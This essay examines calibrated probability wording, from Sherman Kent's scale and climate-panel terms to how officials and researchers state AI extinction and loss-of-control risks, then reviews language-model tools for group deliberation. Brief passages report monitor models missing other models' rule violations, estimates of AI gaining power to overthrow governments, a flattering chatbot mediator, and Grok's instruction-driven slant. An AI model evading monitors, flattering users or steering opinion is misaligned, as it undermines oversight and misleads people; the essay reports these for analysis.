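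That March, Kent's office warned the US government that an attack on Yugoslavia by the Soviet Union's satellite states "should be considered a serious possibility". A few days later, the head of the State Department's planning staff asked Kent what odds the office had in mind. Kent (1964) recalled in *Words of Estimative Probability* that he answered 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. This startled the official, whose staff had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked the colleagues who had approved the sentence with him what odds they had meant. Their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

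The phrase had worked like constructive ambiguity, although nobody had intended it to be ambiguous. Diplomats can leave a word's meaning open because they will meet again to argue about it, but a government deciding whether to prepare for a war needs to know what its analysts think.

### Kent's scale

Kent and Max Foster, a lawyer on the same board, decided to assign numbers to words for probability. They started with 11 phrases, but their evidence was too rough to support such fine distinctions. They then started from the numbers instead and settled on five grades, each with a margin. "Probable", for example, meant 75%, give or take about 12 percentage points. The table lists these grades with the closest terms used by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science.

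| Kent's term | Range | The climate panel's term | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| – | – | Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Almost certain | 87–99% | Very likely | 90–100% |
| Probable | 63–87% | Likely | 66–100% |
| Chances about even | 40–60% | About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Probably not | 20–40% | Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Almost certainly not | 2–12% | Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| – | – | Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

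Kent wanted analysts to use "possible" only for important events whose odds they could not estimate, so that readers would know to make contingency plans. He also wanted them never to put an adjective in front of it. A phrase like "serious possibility" suggests odds without giving them, so the writer can't be wrong.

Some of Kent's colleagues laughed at the scale. Others, whom he called the "poets", argued that he was giving language "a bogus precision", and that many readers would miss the intended meaning however carefully he wrote. A later CIA introduction to the essay concedes that his efforts "did not prevail". This may be partly because the most common word already worked fairly well. *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, Wark's survey of intelligence staff, found general agreement on "probable" and some of its equivalents, but much disagreement about other expressions.

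Governments eventually adopted Kent's idea. A 2015 directive sets percentage ranges for the probability terms American intelligence analysts use, and British analysts have a "probability yardstick". Kent would have disliked the British term "realistic possibility", but readers can look up its meaning, which is a chance of 40% to just under 50%.

The scales don't match, however. The climate panel can call a 5% chance "very unlikely", Kent would have written "almost certainly not", and on the British yardstick it is a "remote chance". Calibrated language (words for likelihood or confidence tied to stated ranges or criteria) helps only readers who know which scale the writer is using.

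### How the climate panel uses its words

The climate panel's ranges overlap, so an event with a 95% chance is "likely" as well as "very likely". Authors are supposed to choose the most precise term their evidence supports.

The panel also has a scale for confidence, which runs from "very low" to "very high" and has no numbers. The level of confidence depends on how good the evidence is and how far experts agree. You might put the chance of heads at 50% both for a coin that a laboratory has tested 10,000 times and for one that a stranger has just handed you, but you would have high confidence only in the first estimate. By convention, authors normally state a likelihood only when their confidence is high or very high, and otherwise give the level of confidence alone.

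At the end of each assessment, government delegates and scientists go through the summary for policymakers line by line. Governments must approve every sentence by consensus, and the scientists can refuse any change that the full report does not support. The calibrated terms are therefore diplomatic as well as scientific vocabulary.

The scale changed what the delegates argue about. In 1995, before the panel had one, they spent hours choosing an adjective for human influence on the climate and settled on "discernible", which nobody could convert into odds. In 2001 the panel judged it "likely" that greenhouse gases had caused most of the recent warming. It raised this to "very likely" in 2007, and in 2013 it called it "extremely likely" (at least 95%) that human influence was the main cause. A delegate who wanted to weaken "very likely" to "likely" would have had to argue that the evidence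 supported a 66% chance but not a 90% one, whereas the diplomats in Geneva who replaced "negotiate" with "elaborate" did not have to defend the change with evidence.

### What readers hear

In an experiment published in 2009, the psychologist David Budescu and colleagues tested whether people outside the panel understand these words as the authors intend. They gave 223 people in the United States sentences from the panel's 2007 report, such as one stating that heatwaves will "very likely" become more frequent, and asked for their lowest, highest and best estimates of the probability the authors meant. Some participants saw only the words, some could also consult the panel's table of definitions, and others saw the numbers in the sentence, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)".

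People tended to choose numbers too close to 50%, taking "very likely" to mean well below 90% and "very unlikely" to mean more than 10%. Access to the table made little difference, but putting the numbers in the sentence brought the estimates closer to the official ranges.

In 2014 Budescu and colleagues reported a much larger study of more than 10,000 people in 24 countries and 17 languages. The pattern was the same nearly everywhere, which suggests that it isn't caused by a quirk of English or a bad translation. Printing the numbers helped again, although many people still gave estimates outside the ranges.

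The scale itself may cause some of this pull towards the middle. "Very likely" covers only the top tenth of the scale, so a careless answer is much more likely to be too low than too high. But carelessness alone would not explain why the numbers helped. Writers should probably put the number beside the word every time, because a key at the back, which some of Kent's supporters had proposed, seems to do little good.

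Misreadings also compound when an argument has several steps. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), an introduction to AI as an extinction threat, says that superintelligence is "very likely" to pursue goals and "very likely" to pursue the wrong ones. If "very likely" means 90% each time, and the second figure assumes that the superintelligence does pursue goals, the chance of both is 81%. A reader who takes it to mean 70% each time gets 49%, and may think *The Problem* presents the outcome as about as likely as not.

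### "We believe, though remain highly uncertain"

On 29 November 2026 the AI Security Institute's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, wrote to the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham. The institute published the text as *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026). Burnham read the letter's conclusion to a committee the next day, and The Straits Times quotes that conclusion. The directors "believe, though remain highly uncertain", that AI "could" exceed people's ability to supervise it if development stays "on the current course", and that serious harm might follow.

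Kent listed "we believe" as a synonym for "probable", so a reader who knows his scale might put the chance at about 75%. But he listed "could" as a synonym for "possible", which carries no odds. When a writer combined two such expressions, Kent thought the one inside the claim should count, regardless of the introductory verb. On that reading, de Zoete and Burnikell told the Prime Minister only that the danger was possible. Another reader might take "highly uncertain" to mean that they were close to 50%. Because the directors gave a warning and also said they were uncertain, they can defend their statement whether or not oversight keeps up with AI.

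They were much more precise about what the institute had measured. Woollacott's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* (2026) reports that the length of cyber tasks AI could complete alone had been doubling every eight months, and that by February the doubling time had fallen to under five months. That raises yearly growth from almost threefold to more than fivefold. ai-monitor's *#waskannschonpassieren* (2026), a German summary of the letter, adds that when OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra monitored another model, it missed 19% of known rule violations, and 51% when it could also see the other model's written reasoning.

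A calibrated forecast could have used these measurements. It would need an event that somebody can check, a deadline, an explanation of "the current course", a likelihood and a level of confidence. For example, with invented figures:

> If companies keep developing models at the present pace and governments add no new rules, it is likely (at least a 66% chance) that by the end of 2027 the best available monitor will miss more than half of the known rule violations in our tests. Our confidence is low, because we have tested only a few models.

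Burnham could have asked whether half was the right threshold, and anyone could have checked the result in January 2028. But the forecast is narrower than the original warning, because a monitor can miss violations that do no harm. The climate panel would also hesitate to state a likelihood with such low confidence. If the directors could not estimate the odds, they would have done better to follow Kent's advice and write that AI may outrun human oversight, but that they could not estimate how likely this was. That is enough reason to make plans, and it is clearer than stating a belief with high uncertainty. The directors wrote only that this "could" happen, but the Prime Minister's Office changed this to say that the world "is approaching" a tipping point.

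Another part of the British government has already used calibrated terms for AI. In January 2024 the National Cyber Security Centre judged that AI would "almost certainly" increase the volume and impact of cyberattacks over the next two years, and printed the yardstick with the assessment. The forecast had a deadline and a likelihood, but the centre did not specify the size of the increase, so even a small one would satisfy it.

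The *International AI Safety Report*, which the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio chairs, is the nearest thing AI has to the climate panel's assessments. Its first full edition, from January 2025, reported that some experts considered loss of control implausible, some thought it likely, and others saw a "modest-likelihood" risk that deserved attention because of its severity. It gave no percentages. A reader can tell that the experts disagree but not whether "modest" means 2% or 20%. Governments nominated advisers to the project but did not approve the text line by line, so Bengio's team could probably adopt a probability scale without diplomatic negotiations. The experts would find it harder to agree on where loss of control belongs on that scale.

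### From a survey to the House of Lords

Some public figures do give numbers, but the numbers can change as people repeat them. In the Lords debate on superintelligence in January 2026, Lord Strasburger cited a 2022 survey of AI researchers. According to Hansard, he said that "a majority assigned at least a 10% chance" to superintelligence causing an outcome as bad as human extinction.

The survey was the work of AI Impacts, a research project that contacted about 4,300 people who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. Of these, 738 replied, or 17%. The answers depended on the question:

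- Asked about the long-run effect of advanced AI, the median respondent gave a 5% chance to an "extremely bad" one, such as human extinction, and 48% of respondents gave at least 10%.
- Asked whether future advances in AI would cause extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, the median respondent again answered 5%.
- Asked about the same outcomes as a result of people being unable to control AI, the median respondent answered 10%. Only 162 people received and answered this question.

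A median of 10% means that at least half of respondents gave 10% or more, so Strasburger's claim roughly fits the last question. On the most widely answered question, just short of a majority gave at least 10%. His wording is closer to a summary of the next survey in the series, from 2023, in which 2,778 researchers took part. Depending on the question, between 38% and 51% of them gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. None of the three 2022 questions used the word "superintelligence".

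He was not far wrong, and "nearly half" would have supported his argument just as well. The bigger problem is that the survey's medians are inconsistent. Losing control of AI is only one way that AI could cause extinction, so extinction by that route cannot be more likely than extinction from AI by any route. Yet the median for the narrower question was twice as high. Different people answered the two questions, so individuals did not necessarily contradict themselves, but the wording seems to have influenced the answers. The 10% figure is the less typical result, which readers cannot tell when it is quoted without the question.

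Strasburger also mentioned reviews of expert opinion that suggest a 5% to 20% probability of existential catastrophe. He did not name the reviews, so listeners could not check the range.

### Numbers that measure different things

Other numbers in the debate look comparable but describe different events.

| Who | Figure | For what | By when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton | 10% | AI wipes out humanity | Within 20 years |
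| Geoffrey Irving | About 50% | Everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI | No date in the statement |
| Paul Christiano | 1 in 3 | A superintelligence exists that could overthrow the government | Within a year, if nobody slows down |

Bensinger and colleagues quote the statement that Hinton's figure comes from, and also quote him as putting the risk at "more than 50%" in April 2024. Hinton has explained that the higher figure is his personal judgement and that a lower one allows for colleagues who are less worried. Either figure is reasonable to report, but a journalist who picks one without that explanation can make Hinton sound either fairly worried or very worried.

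Irving published the 50% figure in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026), eight weeks before the letter to Burnham. Irving has served as the AI Security Institute's chief scientist, so at least one person who knew its work from the inside was willing to give a number. The directors had to write for a whole institute, whose staff may have disagreed as widely as Kent's board did.

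Christiano's one in three, which Patel (2026) summarises in *Paul Christiano*, is the chance that an AI has the ability to overthrow a government. An AI with that ability might never use it, just as several countries could destroy London but have not done so. A headline that put Christiano's estimate beside Irving's one in two would be comparing the chance that AI has this ability with the chance that it kills everyone.

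Calibrated words would work badly for extreme outcomes such as extinction. A 10% chance of extinction is "very unlikely" on the climate panel's scale and "almost certainly not" on Kent's. Both are accurate, but a minister who used either would seem to be dismissing the danger. Kent noticed the same problem when a 30% chance of something important is called "improbable", which makes it sound much too remote. A number such as "one in ten" describes a small chance of an enormous loss more clearly than any adjective.

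### Is a number more than a guess?

Many people distrust such figures because there are no past cases to base them on. A forecaster who gives a 30% chance of rain can look at thousands of similar days, but there is no comparable record of what happens after superintelligence is built. The economist John Maynard Keynes argued in 1937 that there was no basis for calculating the probability of some things, such as a European war or the price of copper 20 years ahead: "We simply do not know." The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor similarly argued in 2024 that estimates of extinction risk from AI are too unreliable to guide policy.

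The spread of estimates supports them. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100. The median "superforecaster", someone with an outstanding record on other questions, gave 0.38%. The two groups debated for months, but their estimates hardly moved closer. A minister who used the experts' figure would value a safety measure about eight times as highly as one who used the superforecasters'.

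Kent answered the charge of bogus precision by arguing that vague words also convey odds. Someone who calls a disaster "distinctly possible" has some likelihood in mind, and so will the listener, but neither can tell whether they agree. Numbers at least make the disagreement visible, as they did with the experts and the superforecasters. A forecaster who is unsure can avoid claiming precision by giving a range, such as "between 1% and 30%".

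Evidence also suggests that numerical probabilities can carry information even when there are no past frequencies to base them on. In 2018 Jeffrey Friedman and colleagues, including Philip Tetlock, analysed nearly 900,000 forecasts of political events, such as whether a particular leader would lose office. Rounding the forecasts to a few broad categories like those on Kent's scale made them less accurate. The forecasters' finer distinctions therefore carried some information, although none of the events had happened before in quite the same circumstances.

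But most of those questions resolved within months, and forecasters could learn from their mistakes. If a forecast of extinction came true, no one would be left to score it. The reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is therefore convincing for events that would precede a catastrophe but weak for the catastrophe itself. The institute could publish numerical forecasts of how many violations monitors will miss, how long agents will work unsupervised or whether another laboratory will report a break-in, and then publish the results. After a few years people would know how often the events it called "likely" happened, much as foreign ministries learned what an "unfriendly act" meant.

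To describe the risk of extinction, the institute could give the range of its experts' estimates with the exact question they answered, or it could call extinction "possible" in Kent's sense. Kent warned that the word stops alerting readers who see it too often, so the institute would have to use it sparingly.

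## Can language models help to build a shared vocabulary?

Schmidt and Zhang want to attach numbers to values, as Kent did to words for likelihood, so that people who can't stand each other's language can at least see where they differ. They hope a language model will then help produce the shared vocabulary that they think everyday language cannot provide. They have not built their system, but other researchers have tested related ones, in which a model either writes a statement that a whole group can support or looks for disagreements the group has missed.

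### Four scores for a political position

Schmidt and Zhang assume that four forces pull on everyone who argues about a rule: order and security, profit, human dignity, and factual truth. They score each force from 1 (weak) to 3 (strong). A company with the scores 2, 3, 1, 1 would care moderately about order, strongly about profit, and little about dignity or truth. People, arguments and countries can all have scores, and the scores can change. They gave the United States 1, 3, 2, 2 for the start of Donald Trump's second term, and 3, 3, 1, 1 by day 167, after Trump had sent troops to Los Angeles and bombed Iran.

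Their most ambitious example is the clash between Klein and Taylor's essay on "end times fascism" and Philip Bobbitt's constitutional analysis.

| | Order and security | Profit | Human dignity | Factual truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Klein and Taylor | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Bobbitt | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 |

Klein and Taylor get a 1 for order because they reject the current government's power as "monstrous", while Bobbitt accepts the state's authority and criticises particular uses of it. Both sides get a 3 for dignity. Schmidt and Zhang infer that the two sides share basic values and differ mainly over how institutions should express them. They suggest that "end times fascism" could be translated into Bobbitt's language as "unprecedented constitutional crisis requiring institutional innovation", and his "prudential approach" into Klein and Taylor's as "systematic legal resistance to authoritarian capture".

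A constitutional lawyer would find the first translation easier to read, but it drops the accusation. Someone can believe there is a constitutional crisis without thinking anyone is a fascist. The second translation adds an accusation. In Bobbitt's theory of constitutional law, a prudential argument weighs the practical advantages and disadvantages of a decision, and a judge using one might conclude that the court should leave the president alone. Schmidt and Zhang don't report asking any of the three writers whether they would accept the new wording.

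The matching 3s for dignity also reflect different positions. Klein and Taylor call for "collective survival ethics", while Bobbitt defends the rule of law. People who agree that dignity matters greatly may still disagree about what it requires, just as people who want AI to be safe disagree about what "safe" means. *Meaning Is Not A Metric* (2025) warns against this kind of simplification, in which a system reduces several interpretations to a single variable.

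### Who assigns the scores?

Schmidt and Zhang assigned all the scores themselves, partly from Wikipedia, and nobody else scored the same material independently. A second scorer would have helped, because their scores for Confucius are inconsistent. They give the society he lived in a 3 for human dignity when they explain the method, but a 1 a few pages later. The score for profit in his own writings also changes, from 1 to 2. These may just be slips, but they are large for a three-point scale.

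Researchers can check such judgements even when a machine makes them. *Can AI Gauge Deliberative Quality?* (Puschmann, 2026) compares how accurately several language models classify online comments by features such as civility, emotion and storytelling, then applies one of the models to 64,223 German-language comments about climate change. Readers can find out how often the model misclassifies comments, even if they dislike the categories.

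Schmidt and Zhang also describe power as the dominant force in China, capital in the United States and morality in the European Union. They add that all four forces act everywhere, but the labels are still open to dispute. The EU grew out of a common market in coal and steel, and by day 167 of their own example the United States scored as high for order as for profit. They want a vocabulary that each side can use without the others finding it intolerable, but a Chinese official would probably find it intolerable to read that China stands for control and Europe for human dignity.

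They concede that they have so far produced "a frame rather than a jargon", and the planned system is meant to supply the jargon. A user would describe a question about regulation and the parties' starting positions. The system would search a library of scored texts, such as negotiation records, and pass the relevant ones to a language model, which would draft a response. Someone would assess the draft, and the system would add the draft and the assessment to the library.

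Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation, and it is now routine. Schmidt and Zhang judged the system feasible after asking a language model for the minimum investment required and finding that they could verify the answer. The greater doubt is whether the system would help people in a real dispute, which they would need to test in an experiment with people.

### The Habermas Machine

The best-known experiment of this kind is *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* by Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), most of them at Google DeepMind. They named their system the Habermas Machine because Habermas thought that people who deliberate under ideal conditions would reach agreement. A total of 5,734 British adults took part in the experiments, usually in groups of five. They discussed questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16, but never spoke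 to one another directly:

1. Each person privately wrote a short opinion.
2. One language model drafted many possible group statements. A second predicted how each person would rank them, and the system chose the best drafts by simulating an election.
3. The group ranked these drafts, and each person wrote a private criticism of the winner.
4. The system wrote new drafts that took account of the criticisms, and the group ranked those.

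In a separate test with 75 groups, one member of each group wrote a rival statement, with some training and the promise of a bonus. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time and the human's 44%. This is a modest lead over amateurs, and the study did not include professional mediators.

To see whether opinions moved, Tessler and colleagues measured the gap between the percentage of a group who agreed with a proposal and the percentage who disagreed. The gap grew by about eight points on average. In a group of five where everyone takes a side, it widens by 40 points when one person switches to the majority, so the average effect is equivalent to about one switch for every five discussions. In the first set of groups, the share unanimously on one side rose from 22.8% to 38.6%.

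In a comparison group, people read and rated one another's opinions without a mediator, and their agreement did not change, so exposure to other views alone is unlikely to explain the result. But opinions also seemed to converge when the group preferred the human mediator's statement. The benefit may therefore come from having any mediator, with the machine mainly making mediation cheaper and faster. The team then repeated the experiment with 200 people representative of the British population. Opinions shifted in a common direction on five of nine questions, including prisons and asylum, but not on Brexit.

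Later experiments with other systems have had mixed results. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (2026), groups decided how to divide money between charities, and their average satisfaction was 4.5 with or without a language model in the conversation. In *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation* (2026), a chatbot prepared people for a negotiation. Its messages contained praise or approval about twice as often as those of human mediators (36.6% against 18.9%). After talking to the chatbot, people considered the disputed issues slightly more important, while those who had talked to a human considered them less important. A flattering mediator may therefore make people hold more firmly to their positions. The researchers then rewrote the chatbot's instructions so that it would challenge people more.

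### Do these tools clarify words or smooth over differences?

The Habermas Machine selects statements that people will endorse, and vague wording makes a statement easier to endorse. Suppose it gives a group of five the statement "People must keep meaningful control of powerful AI." All five may support it without finding out that one of them thinks it requires an off-switch and another thinks a person must approve every important decision. When diplomats leave a word open, they know that they are doing so.

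There is some evidence that this did not happen in the original study, where independent readers judged the machine's statements clearer and more informative than the human ones. But those groups were small, and in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) warn that in large groups the same method might produce "short, bland statements that say little of substance". They suggest dividing 1,000 people into 100 tables of ten, finding a statement for each table, and then combining the statements in two further rounds. Participants could inspect the wording at every stage, but if those at the first tables agree on an ambiguous word, they have no particular reason to question it in the later rounds.

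A group statement can also play down a minority's objections. On average, 29% of a group held the minority view, and by the researchers' measure the Habermas Machine gave that view a weight of 29% in its first statement and 36% in its revised one. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested 18 general-purpose models on 3,000 opinions and found that their summaries, by contrast, tended to under-represent minority positions. A government that asks a chatbot to summarise a public consultation should not expect the Habermas Machine's results.

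Some critics reject consensus as an aim. According to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), Volpe argues that Habermas never wanted deliberation to be organised around reaching consensus. Oleart and Palomo Hernández (2025), in *Why AI Technosolutionism Harms Democracy and Deliberation*, object that such tools turn political conflicts into technical problems. These are good reasons not to let the machine's statement settle a question, but weaker reasons not to use the machine at all, because designers could instruct the same system to describe where a group disagrees, as *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) points out. That description would be more useful for building a shared vocabulary than a statement everyone can accept.

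### Finding the disagreements people miss

*Illusion of Alignment* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool for this purpose. In its example, a technical lead tells an engineer to learn "Torch" before fixing a program. The engineer agrees and studies PyTorch, the modern tool, but the lead meant an older one that the client still uses. Their conversation contains no disagreement, so a model that only looks for arguments will miss the misunderstanding.

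The model reads the transcript and writes a few multiple-choice questions, which everyone answers separately. If two people choose different answers, they have found something to discuss. Two ministers who both support "human control" might get this question: "An AI agent worked all night while nobody watched it, but an engineer could have stopped it at any time. Was it under human control?" This method can reveal a disagreement even when people think they agree, whereas Chalmers's method of dropping a disputed word works only once people suspect that the word is causing trouble.

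Liu and colleagues tested a specially trained model in 18 real meetings with 43 people. It found an average of 2.89 disagreements per meeting that nobody had voiced and that the participants confirmed were genuine. The researchers also tested nine general models on invented conversations with known disagreements. The best, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, found 58% of the disagreements, and more than half of its scored questions revealed nothing useful. When the researchers also gave it the speakers' private goals and assumptions, it found 84%. Newer models may reason better, but they still won't have access to what people have kept to themselves.

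Only 24.2% of the disagreements in the invented conversations were about definitions. Others were about matters such as the standard for success or what to do next. This shows that the questions can reveal differences that a glossary would miss. However, the figure doesn't measure how common verbal disputes are in real life, because a language model wrote the conversations to the researchers' specifications.

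In *“Risk” vs. “Risk” vs. “Risk”*, the software engineer Jeffrey Snover describes a tool called the AI Rosetta Stone, which lists 45 standard senses for 24 terms from the AI debate. It stops an AI agent from using any of these terms until the agent has chosen a sense. For example, when a witness tells Congress that "we need stronger oversight of AI", the tool distinguishes between oversight as a kill switch, as an audit after release, and as decisions by the communities affected. Three lawmakers could all vote for stronger oversight, each with a different one of these meanings in mind, then spend years fighting over how to carry it out.

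A term gets onto the list only if the rival camps all use it and mean different enough things by it. "Compute" was left out because they all meant roughly the same thing. If the tool can't identify the sense of a word with enough confidence, it labels the word ambiguous. Snover admits coining most of the senses and keeps a public-style log of them.

The tool's weakness is that it sorts speakers into three camps and associates each camp with one sense of a word. It links "risk" in the sense of extinction with people it calls Safetyists, and "risk" in the sense of corporate power with Skeptics. It might assign only one of these senses to a speaker who worries about both. The senses of "oversight" are also compatible, since a single law could require a kill switch, an audit and a public vote.

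Precision can also come too early. A drafting tool that required exact wording might have prevented agreement on Resolution 242. Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026), in *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs*, call this danger "coalition fracture", in which a group that cooperates under a loose word falls apart when a machine fixes the word's meaning. People drafting a slogan or a first diplomatic text may reasonably switch such a tool off, but it should stay on when they draft a law that carries prison sentences.

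None of these studies measured whether people came to use a word in the same way, which is what a shared vocabulary requires. A fairly inexpensive experiment could measure this. Researchers could ask groups to agree on a rule about "human control", giving some groups a machine-written statement, some a set of diagnostic questions, and some no help. Each member would then decide alone whether the rule covers each of ten test cases. If the statement raised support for the rule but left members as divided over the cases as before, it would have hidden their disagreement without resolving it.

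### When the machine is part of the argument

A more basic objection is that language models are part of what people are arguing about, and the companies that make them have an interest in the outcome. If citizens used the Habermas Machine to discuss a limit on superintelligence, a system built by Google DeepMind would write their statement of common ground about a rule that would apply to the company.

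Schmidt and Zhang see part of the problem. They call it apparently paradoxical to build a shared vocabulary with language models, which they say are corrupting that vocabulary. They also argue that whoever labels a model's training data decides how it frames the world, and cite Meta's purchase of 49% of the labelling company Scale AI for $14.3 billion. By the same reasoning, whoever scores the negotiation records in their library would have considerable power over the system's answers. Since the system would add its own drafts to the library, a slant in early drafts could also carry over into later ones.

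Gur-Arieh and colleagues explain that a model fixing a word's meaning differs from a judge or a dictionary doing so because huge numbers of people consult the same few models, often treat the answer as final, and have nobody to appeal to. One of their examples is an American judge, Kevin Newsom, who asked ChatGPT whether installing an in-ground trampoline counts as "landscaping". The answer was yes, but differently worded prompts produced a no. Newsom had to give reasons for his ruling, and another court could review it, but no such procedure applied to the chatbot's choice between two defensible meanings.

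There is already some evidence of this danger. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) examined a button on the social network X that has the chatbot Grok explain a post. On posts about abortion, the explanations leaned towards the pro-life side, which the paper traced to one part of the instructions X gave the model. Its simulations suggest that such a slant can grow as it spreads through a network. A similar instruction could affect what millions of readers take "AI safety" to mean.

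A developer with a stake in a debate doesn't always build a biased tool. Tessler and colleagues checked whether the slant of their machine's statements predicted how people changed their minds, and found no evidence that it did. But they tested this on subjects like prisons and the minimum wage, where Google has less at stake than in AI regulation. The test would be worth repeating on a proposal to license large training runs.

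Keeping language models out of the debate is no longer realistic. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes them as intermediaries that already help people understand political information and express their own views. A public tool with known rules could be easier to inspect than thousands of private conversations with chatbots, and several safeguards would make it easier to trust.

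The simplest way for a language model to help is to ask questions and leave the wording to people. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (Revel, 2026) describes an experiment with 1,173 Americans in 391 groups. Before a discussion, a chatbot helped some participants examine their own views without pushing them towards any position. Their discussions scored about 0.3 standard deviations higher for quality than those of people who had not reflected beforehand. The gain over people who had reflected alone was nearly as large, so reflecting without help seems to have made little difference. A chatbot's questions can still steer people, but participants can ignore a bad question more easily than a polished definition.

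A second safeguard is to use models from different makers. *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (2026) found that mixed groups of AI agents were less likely than uniform groups to settle on a shared bias, although the debates were highly simplified. Variety matters even more between countries, because *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (2026) warns that models may take an overly Western view and worsen disputes between cultures. American and Chinese officials could each have a model from their own country write questions about what counts as an "AI incident", and then both groups of officials could answer both sets. This would work like a parallel glossary, but with test cases instead of definitions.

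Minorities could also have a guaranteed right to block a statement. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (2026) adapts a voting rule called the proportional veto core to machine-written text. Roughly, if 30% of participants all prefer more than 70% of the possible statements to the proposed one, they can reject it. This doesn't protect them from a statement they like because they have misread it.

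Liu and colleagues would let a model look for hidden disagreements only if everyone in the conversation consents and can see the questions and results. The model's guesses about people's assumptions may be wrong, so they advise employers not to use the results to judge staff, and they treat a split answer as a reason to talk. For a public debate about AI, organisers should also publish the model's instructions, so that participants can check whether a company with a stake in the rule under debate helped write the questions.
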